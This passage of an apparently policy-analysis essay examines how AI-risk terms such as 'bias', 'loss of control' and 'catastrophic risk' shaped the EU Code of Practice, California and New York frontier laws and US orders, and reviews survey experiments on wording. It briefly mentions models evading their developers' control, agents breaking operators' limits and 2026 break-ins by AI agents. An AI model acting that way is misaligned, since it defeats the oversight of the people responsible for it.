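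### Attempts to join the two fields

The International AI Safety Report, the review led by Yoshua Bengio, covers both bias and loss of control. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter to the European Commission, quotes a passage from the review that lists biased outputs among the harms that are "already well established", along with scams and sexual images made without consent. Groups from both sides signed the letter, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the free-speech group Article 19, as well as The Future Society and Pour Demain, which work on risks from advanced models.

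Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, trace the problem to two more ordinary words, "risk" and "harm". They say that a harm has already happened while a risk lies ahead, and that companies prefer to discuss risks because doing so admits no damage. They want policymakers to distinguish the two but oversee both. Their examples of muddled usage are convincing, including a Microsoft list that classes "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, but they do not point to a law that came out worse because of the muddle. The distinction also does not separate ethics from safety very well, since the hiring model has already harmed some women and poses a risk to the next applicants.

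### How discrimination left the EU's main list

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft it, including Bengio, Rishi Bommasani and Markus Anderljung. Bommasani had helped introduce the term "foundation model", and Anderljung had helped introduce the current meaning of "frontier AI". The experts had to decide which risks every such developer must assess.

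| Version | Loss of control | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six listed risks | One of six listed risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five, as "loss of human oversight" | One of five |
| Third draft, March 2025 | One of four, under its old name | On a separate list for "potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | One of four | An example to draw on when looking for further risks |

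The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) treated discrimination and loss of control alike, but still drew complaints from technical and rights groups. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the code's list of risks favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms backed by evidence (CDT, 2024). Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* warned that developers would focus so much on the speculative categories that they would neglect the others, or handle them badly by testing a model without considering where people use it.

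The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* described discrimination in more detail, giving the examples of many organisations using a model to make important automated decisions and of a model passing "illegal discriminatory patterns" to products built on it. This is the hiring example on a larger scale. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, say that this draft made it optional to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the draft still lists it among the risks that signatories must treat as systemic.

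The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) narrowed the list to risks that its drafters described as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. They called the removed risks serious but "better addressed" by the AI Act's rules on finished systems and by EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters thought that those who build products on a model should be responsible for protecting rights, because the model's developer cannot foresee every such product. Tech Policy Press noted that, as a result, developers had to define severity levels for the four main risks but could choose whether to do so for the rest.

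The drafters took their phrase from the Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). A strict reading of the phrase excludes discrimination, because weaker models discriminate too. But the same definition mentions effects on fundamental rights, and recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies". A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

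People who had negotiated the Act rejected the strict reading. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, wrote that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the three-way deal between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. They accused the drafters of confusing two steps. The Act uses capabilities to decide which models belong in the upper tier, they argued, and the developer of such a model must then assess every serious risk it poses, including risks to rights. This reading fits the recital well, but it fits less well with the word "specific", which the negotiators had left in the definition.

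CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) challenged the strict reading by its own standard, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds generally, some discrimination grows with capability. The four risks that stayed on the list are also matters of degree, since weak models and ordinary criminals can manipulate people too.

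CDT also doubted that other laws would fill the gap. Suppose a recruitment firm builds a tool on a large model that has absorbed a preference for men. The firm must reduce the risks it can reasonably address through the tool's design, but it cannot retrain the model. The Act's duty to check training data for bias would apply to the model's developer only if the developer also supplied the tool. The platform law's risk assessments apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the digital markets law has no rules on fundamental rights. CDT says the firm's duty would not cover faults in the model. That goes a little too far, because the firm could test several models and pick a fairer one, though it would have little information about how developers had trained them.

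The gap could be wider than CDT described. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) warned that unclear rules on which systems count as high-risk "could lead to loopholes in practice". A tool that fell outside that category would avoid most of the duties the drafters were relying on.

Commercial and diplomatic interests may also explain the change. Fortune (2025) reported that American AI companies had stepped up their lobbying and that the negotiators suspected the Commission of trying to please the Trump administration. The civil society letter said the chairs were "under huge pressure" to shorten the Code so that more companies would sign.

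The final text, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, dropped the separate optional list but kept the four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Developers must always assess these four risks, as CSET explains, and must also look for others, with non-discrimination among the examples. But another risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. A developer that reads "specific" strictly can consider discrimination, conclude that it fails this test and assess it no further.

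Torchio and Goodger welcomed the end of the two-tier list but asked the AI Office to add discrimination to the named risks when it next revises the Code. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that Brando Benifei, who had led the protest in March, accepted the result as a compromise.

Elsewhere, the Code lists tendencies that can make a model dangerous, using terms from both fields. They include "misalignment with human intent", "misalignment with human values (e.g. disregard for fundamental rights)" and "discriminatory bias". The hiring model's fault could fall under any of these. So the drafters accepted bias as a possible *source* of systemic risk but left discrimination off the list of risks that developers must always assess.

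The names had little to do with this. The drafters renamed "loss of control" as "loss of human oversight", then changed it back because commenters found the original clearer. It was a main risk under either name. The drafters dropped discrimination because of how they read one phrase in a definition. Lobbying may have made that reading more attractive, but the phrase had been in the Act since the negotiations of late 2023.

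### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to AGORA's copy of the act. An earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The act requires both the threshold level of harm and one of these three behaviors, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the behaviors beside the casualty threshold as if any one item would be enough.

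The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 originally used a different term. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) explains as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. As late as December, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed the definition of harm as an important difference from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, then negotiated a compromise that replaced much of it. The two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster.

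When New York replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", it halved the number of victims needed to meet the definition, although "catastrophic" sounds more extreme. The numbers changed because New York copied California, and the new name was a by-product. New York's definition also excludes risks from lawful federal activity, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

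Discrimination falls outside both laws, whatever its scale. Thousands of employers might use hiring tools built on one frontier model that wrongly rejects a million women, costing those women $2 billion in wages. Even if a court counted the lost wages as damage, the harm would not come from a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime of the kind listed or a model escaping control.

Those women would have to rely on other laws. Maldonado points to Colorado's statute on automated decisions, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act and California's rules on automated decision-making. Unlike frontier laws, which apply to the companies that build a system, these laws apply to how people use it. Ordinary employment law also forbids discrimination, whether it comes from a frontier model, a points table or a manager's prejudice.

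### "Bias" as a political complaint

US federal policy gave "bias" another meaning. In January 2025 President Trump ordered that American AI be free from "ideological bias". That July he signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the order as keeping the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas".

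In the older sense, a biased system treats some group of people unfairly, while the order uses the word for a system that favours a political outlook and lists "unconscious bias" itself among the concepts that can distort a model. Both complaints can be fair. A model that misstates history to suit its developer's views is faulty, and the order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. But the same change can reduce bias in one sense and add it in the other. If a developer adjusted the hiring model until it shortlisted men and women at equal rates, many fairness researchers would see an improvement, while an official applying the order's reasoning might see a social agenda. If the developer only removed the rugby clue, neither the researchers nor the official would have much reason to object.

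Federal researchers had encountered the new meaning of "bias" before the July order. Wired reported in March 2025 that the standards institute NIST had rewritten its research agreement for outside partners of the US AI Safety Institute. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted and asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In the earlier version, it had encouraged them to work on the problem of models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth.

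The agreement thus dropped both camps' preferred terms. Research on misbehaving models continued, however, and the federal guidance of October 2026 covers "control incidents" but not discrimination.

The order on "woke AI" applies only to language models that agencies buy, so it does not regulate hiring by private employers. An order of April 2025 mattered more to the rejected women. It directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results without proof of intent, which is how a case against the hiring model would normally begin. Applicants can still sue under the civil rights statutes, but with less help from the government. Trump's opposition to diversity programmes explains both orders well enough, and the new use of "bias" probably resulted from that policy.

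### One law or two

Maldonado argues for keeping the two kinds of harm in separate laws. Frontier laws cover a few developers because their models could cause exceptional damage, and adding discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data would turn the frontier category into "a catch-all". A company can discriminate with software far too simple to count as a frontier model, so a frontier law would miss most cases. Rules on catastrophic risk also have to work before release, because nobody can usefully compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic the way a tribunal can compensate a woman who lost a job.

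Separate laws are also easier to pass. A legislator who cares about bioweapons need not take a position on equal shortlisting rates, an issue that divides American politicians by party. But a government can then pass one law and neglect the other. California and New York have frontier laws partly because the duties in them are narrow, and a state that copied only those laws would not address bias in hiring.

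CDT's argument points to a more serious weakness, because some discrimination begins in the model but appears only in use. If thousands of hiring tools use the same model, each employer sees a few dozen applicants, too few to reveal a small but consistent preference for men. The model's developer could find that preference by running a million test applications, and only the developer can change the original training. A law on use puts the duty on the employer, who has the least information, and a law on catastrophic risk gives the developer no reason to look for this kind of bias.

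Legislators could close that gap without merging the laws by requiring developers of widely used models to test for discrimination and give the results to the companies that build on those models. Employment law would still govern the hiring decision. Maldonado accepts that the two sets of laws "can and should cross reference each other where appropriate". The second draft of the EU's Code came close to this arrangement. It would have made developers assess large-scale discrimination and left the high-risk rules in place for everyone else.

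## Whether wording changes what people support

Campaigners, ministers and companies usually choose a term because they expect people to react to it in a certain way. Researchers can test whether people do by running a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to different wordings of the same question and compare the answers. Because the groups differ only by chance, a large difference in their answers probably comes from the wording.

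### "Killer robots" in the polls

In 2013 Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who had interviewed the campaigners, used the polling firm YouGov to ask 1,000 Americans about fully autonomous weapons. According to Duck of Minerva's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), 55 per cent opposed the weapons, 26 per cent favoured them and 18 per cent were unsure. Of those surveyed, 53 per cent supported the new campaign for a ban. Opposition to the weapons was highest among active-duty troops.

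People can oppose autonomous weapons without hearing them called "killer robots". In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the UN's term, and 61 per cent opposed their use while 22 per cent supported it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for the survey, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019), but the wording did not obviously favour the campaign's position.

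In a 2018 experiment, which they summarise in Good Authority, Carpenter and Kevin Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about the science-fiction films and series they had seen. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not make people more opposed to them. Half the sample answered the film questions first, which should have put cinema robots in their minds, but this made no significant difference either. The exception was heavy viewers of science fiction, who were more opposed than other people, and more opposed still if they had answered the film questions first.

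With about 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference between them is around six percentage points, so Carpenter and Young could have missed a small effect of the film questions. People also chose for themselves how much science fiction to watch, and fans may oppose the weapons for some other reason. Even so, the result is awkward for both sides of the old argument about the label, because campaigners hoped it would alarm people and their opponents complained that it did.

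In a 2016 experiment, Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, told some respondents that autonomous weapons were more effective than the alternatives or would protect American troops, and told others that they were no more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, concludes that opposition depends on context. He therefore thought it was too early to say that the weapons offend the "public conscience", a standard in the law of war that Human Rights Watch had cited against them.

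Carpenter objected that every scenario favoured the weapons. None described a robot that malfunctioned or killed civilians. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), she compared the method to measuring opinion on torture by describing a ticking bomb. She also thought Horowitz's own figures supported her. Among people who had read no scenario, 48 per cent opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them, and half of respondents were still opposed after reading the favourable versions. The extra support may have come mostly from people who had been unsure, but neither post gives detailed enough figures to tell.

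Horowitz replied that Carpenter had already established that most people start out opposed, so he wanted to know whether favourable arguments could change that. He expected unfavourable arguments to increase opposition. His experiment shows that opinion can change, but not what people would think after hearing both sides in a debate. His respondents were a convenience sample, and most research of this kind has been done in the United States. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* warns that such experiments often describe the targets as "terrorists", which may raise approval artificially.

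The experiments suggest that people respond much more to claims about what a weapon does than to its name. A government that wants public support for autonomous weapons would gain more by saying that the weapons save soldiers' lives than by eliminating the phrase "killer robots".

### "AI", "algorithm" and "computer program"

Names have clearer effects when people know nothing else about a system. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested ten terms for software that makes or supports decisions. In their first study, 397 people, most of them British, each rated one term without any description of the system. Those given "artificial intelligence" rated it as harder to control and more like a person than those given "computer program" did. The choice of term explained 44 per cent of the variation in how familiar the system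 seemed, 18 per cent in how capable it seemed and 14 per cent in how controllable it seemed.

The same people then judged whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, including diagnosing illness and predicting whether an offender would reoffend. The term made no significant difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suggest that once people compare a machine with a human, they may treat every term as meaning "not a human".

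In the second study, 622 people read a short story about an employee. In one version, software assigned him a machine to check in a factory, and in the other it evaluated his phone calls with customers. People thought the evaluation was fairer, and trusted it more, when the software was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" instead of "artificial intelligence". Calling it a "computer program" made no significant difference. But for assigning factory work, "sophisticated statistical model" got the worst ratings, so a company can't rely on one term to reassure people about every use.

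Langer and colleagues also repeated part of an earlier study, in which people trusted an algorithm about as much as a human manager to assign work. They got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but people trusted "artificial intelligence" significantly less than a manager. They conclude that a researcher's choice of term can determine a study's results. This is probably true, but it does not fully explain the difference between these two studies, because trust was also lower for "algorithm", the term the earlier study used.

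These results matter for rules on hiring software and benefits tools, which companies describe in many ways. A vendor that calls its employee-rating tool a "statistical model" may face less suspicion than one that calls it AI. But nobody in either study answered a question about regulation, and people can distrust a system without wanting a law against it.

### "Extinction", "superintelligence", "safety" and "security"

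Research on the vocabulary of AI risk is less able to isolate the effect of wording, because the messages compared usually differ in content too. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups of respondents.

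This method ranks messages against each other but does not show whether any of them changed a person's opinion or led anyone to sign a petition. With only three messages on each theme, one low-scoring message can pull down the average. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme's average was zero, so exact wording mattered. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign organisations, and they were looking for messages that would mobilise people.

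Americans take the risk of losing control of AI seriously when asked about it directly. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which 84 per cent agreed that this risk is serious and that Congress should address it. The question included no opposing argument, and leaving one out tends to raise agreement. People can also agree that a danger is serious and still care more about their jobs.

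The same poll allows a rough comparison between "safety" and "security". It found that 71 per cent of voters supported mandatory safety testing before release, while 59 per cent supported federal national-security testing. Safety testing had the support of 72 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans. National-security testing had the support of 56 per cent of Democrats and 65 per cent of Republicans, so it was less popular than safety testing even among Republicans. If politicians dropped "safety" because they thought Republican voters disliked the word, this poll suggests they were wrong. But the two proposals also differed in other ways, and some voters may have objected to the federal government doing the testing.

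The alternative that pollsters offer can affect support far more than any label. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but only 21 per cent chose a ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Supporters and opponents of a ban on superintelligence could therefore each commission an honest poll and report a large majority on their side.

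Most polls on superintelligence have described it without comparing different names for it. The AI Policy Institute asked about "AI smarter than humans", and 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build it until they can show they can control it. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* used the term "superhuman AI" and found that two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developers built it without proper safeguards. A proper test would present the same proposal to all respondents, using the word "superintelligence" for half of them and a plain description for the other half. This would be especially useful now that the US government uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI.

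A long argument may persuade people more than wording does. In March 2026, 89 people completed surveys before and after a talk and debate at Harvard about a book that predicts human extinction from superintelligent AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. These people had chosen to attend and were already worried, and the study had no comparison group. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and a fifth lowered them.

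### The distraction argument

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, among others, argue that talk of extinction does active harm because it draws attention away from what AI is already doing to people. The argument has four premises:

1. The attention available for AI's dangers is limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a large share of it.
3. Present harms, such as bias and wrongful arrests, therefore lose public support.
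4. Regulators therefore neglect those harms.

Summits have a fixed number of sessions and legislatures have a fixed number of days, so their attention is limited. People's worry may not be limited in the same way, because someone who starts to fear one danger from AI may become more suspicious of the technology in general.

According to *Big bang, low bar*, AI extinction was discussed in the White House and Downing Street in 2023. The general public showed less interest. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit. According to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), academics led Sweden's media debate about AI risk more than politicians did.

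The claim that present harms lose public support is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone.

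The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
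| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The extinction headlines made people take existential harm somewhat more seriously and did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harm. In Study 1, they increased that concern. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harm was a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. Study 3 used the same scale with more people and found no such drop. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

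This is good evidence against the premise about public support, at least in the short run. But participants read five headlines once, whereas newspapers covered extinction for months. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly, while a minister with time for one bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, accepts the finding about individuals but says it leaves open how institutions set agendas, award funds and direct regulators' attention.

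The evidence from governments is mixed on whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports from 18 AI committees in American states with academic research on how people interact with computers. Misinformation appeared in 44 per cent of the reports and excessive reliance on AI in 27 per cent, and the committees also discussed bias. None discussed AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human ones, though 48 per cent of the relevant research did. Talk of extinction therefore evidently did not displace present harms in these reports. However, counting topics is a rough measure of attention, and state governments have good reason to concentrate on present harms because they run schools, police forces and benefit offices.

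The Bletchley Park summit, Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's Code of Practice are better examples for critics, because all three paid more attention to severe risks than to discrimination. But in each case officials or drafters said that other forums, departments or laws would deal with discrimination, so concern about extinction may not have made them lose interest in it. California has separate rules on catastrophic risk and automated decisions, which shows that a government can address both.

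Another version of the distraction argument does not depend on public concern. In this version, warnings about all-powerful AI make the technology look impressive, which attracts investment and gives technology executives more influence over the rules. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts that the warnings caused the investment and offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both. It accepts that executives who oppose regulation while promoting self-regulation could divert attention from present harms. Experiments with headlines cannot settle whether this happens, because the influence would be on investors and ministers, through meetings and money.

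### "Doomers" and science fiction

Dismissive names could matter more to officials and experts, who have professional reputations to protect, than to the public. A civil servant may hesitate to write a memo about "AI doomsday" for fear that colleagues will laugh at it.

Critics have used such language. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a *Washington Post* article whose sources said the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". In *Scientific American*, Hanna and Bender referred to "AI doomers" and called machines that go rogue a "fantasy". Even Emma Hoes, whose experiments weakened the distraction argument, announced them by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomed the findings, called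 the phrase "totally inappropriate".

These examples show that critics use mocking words, but not that the words persuade anyone. A person who already finds extinction implausible will naturally call it science fiction. Some experts object to the claim itself, so a politer name would not satisfy them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all". Another thought the more pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically.

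Some evidence suggests that fictional associations make experts wary. The experts in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* disliked the stories that people commonly tell about AI, and most of the experts traced those stories to science fiction. One said that vivid scenarios about AGI are easy to talk about, but that this does not make them the greatest risk. That caution is reasonable, and it applies to any gripping story about AI.

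Experts' concerns do not divide neatly into respectable and far-fetched dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent).

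*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts how a House of Lords committee responded to warnings of extinction from AI. The committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But it also said that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks and noted the lack of early-warning signs. In effect, it accepted part of the concern under the name "catastrophic risk" while rejecting a more dramatic version. The two terms describe different claims, though, so the committee may have been judging likelihood rather than reacting to wording.

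By 2026 officials were taking loss of control much more seriously, as the American guidance on "control incidents" and the British announcement of possible new protections show. Warnings from the heads of AI companies may have contributed, but some of them had already signed the extinction statement in 2023, and critics still dismissed the idea, partly because they suspected the companies of promoting their products. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 probably did more to make the concern credible than another warning from an executive could.

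Officials also adopted narrower terms. The American guidance and the British announcement both refer to control or oversight, not extinction. These terms may be easier for a ministry to use, but they also commit it to a smaller claim that has more evidence behind it. A regulator can investigate an agent that breaks its operator's limits without deciding whether AI could kill everyone.

### From public opinion to a regulator's decision

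Even a large effect on opinion would not necessarily change a rule. The effect would have to last beyond the survey and persist after people hear opposing arguments. People would have to care enough to vote, protest or write to a legislator. Officials would have to notice, and they would need a reason to act and the power to do so.

Many issues fail because people do not care enough. Trippenbach and colleagues report a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They also cite research showing that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public pays little attention to an issue. If so, a name that slightly raises concern about AI may have no effect on legislation until AI becomes an issue that decides elections.

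In 2026, American AI policy differed sharply from what voters supported. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22, but an executive order that month made participation voluntary. Only 16 per cent wanted to bar states from regulating AI, yet Trump's policy framework calls for overriding state laws. No plausible change of wording would have made these majorities much clearer.

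Public opinion on autonomous weapons had an unusual route to officials. The law of war mentions the "public conscience", so polling could count as a legal argument. Carpenter writes in Good Authority that Article 36, the British disarmament group, invited her to present her survey to delegates at a side event during the Geneva talks. But the talks required consensus, so any state could still block a treaty regardless of public opinion.

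Officials may also respond to wording differently from survey respondents. They have advisers, hear from lobbyists and deal with the same subject repeatedly, so a label should influence them less once they know the subject well. The Harvard survey fits this expectation, since newcomers became more worried and self-described experts did not. A legislator who has just joined a technology committee may respond more like the newcomers.

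There is little direct evidence of how wording affects officials. Committee reports show which risks officials discuss, but not whether different names would have changed that. A researcher could test this by sending legislators' offices the same short briefing under randomly assigned titles, such as "AI extinction risk", "loss of control" and "AI security". Comparing how many offices ask for a meeting under each title would be a better guide to a name's political value than another public poll, though it would not show whether the legislators later voted for a bill.
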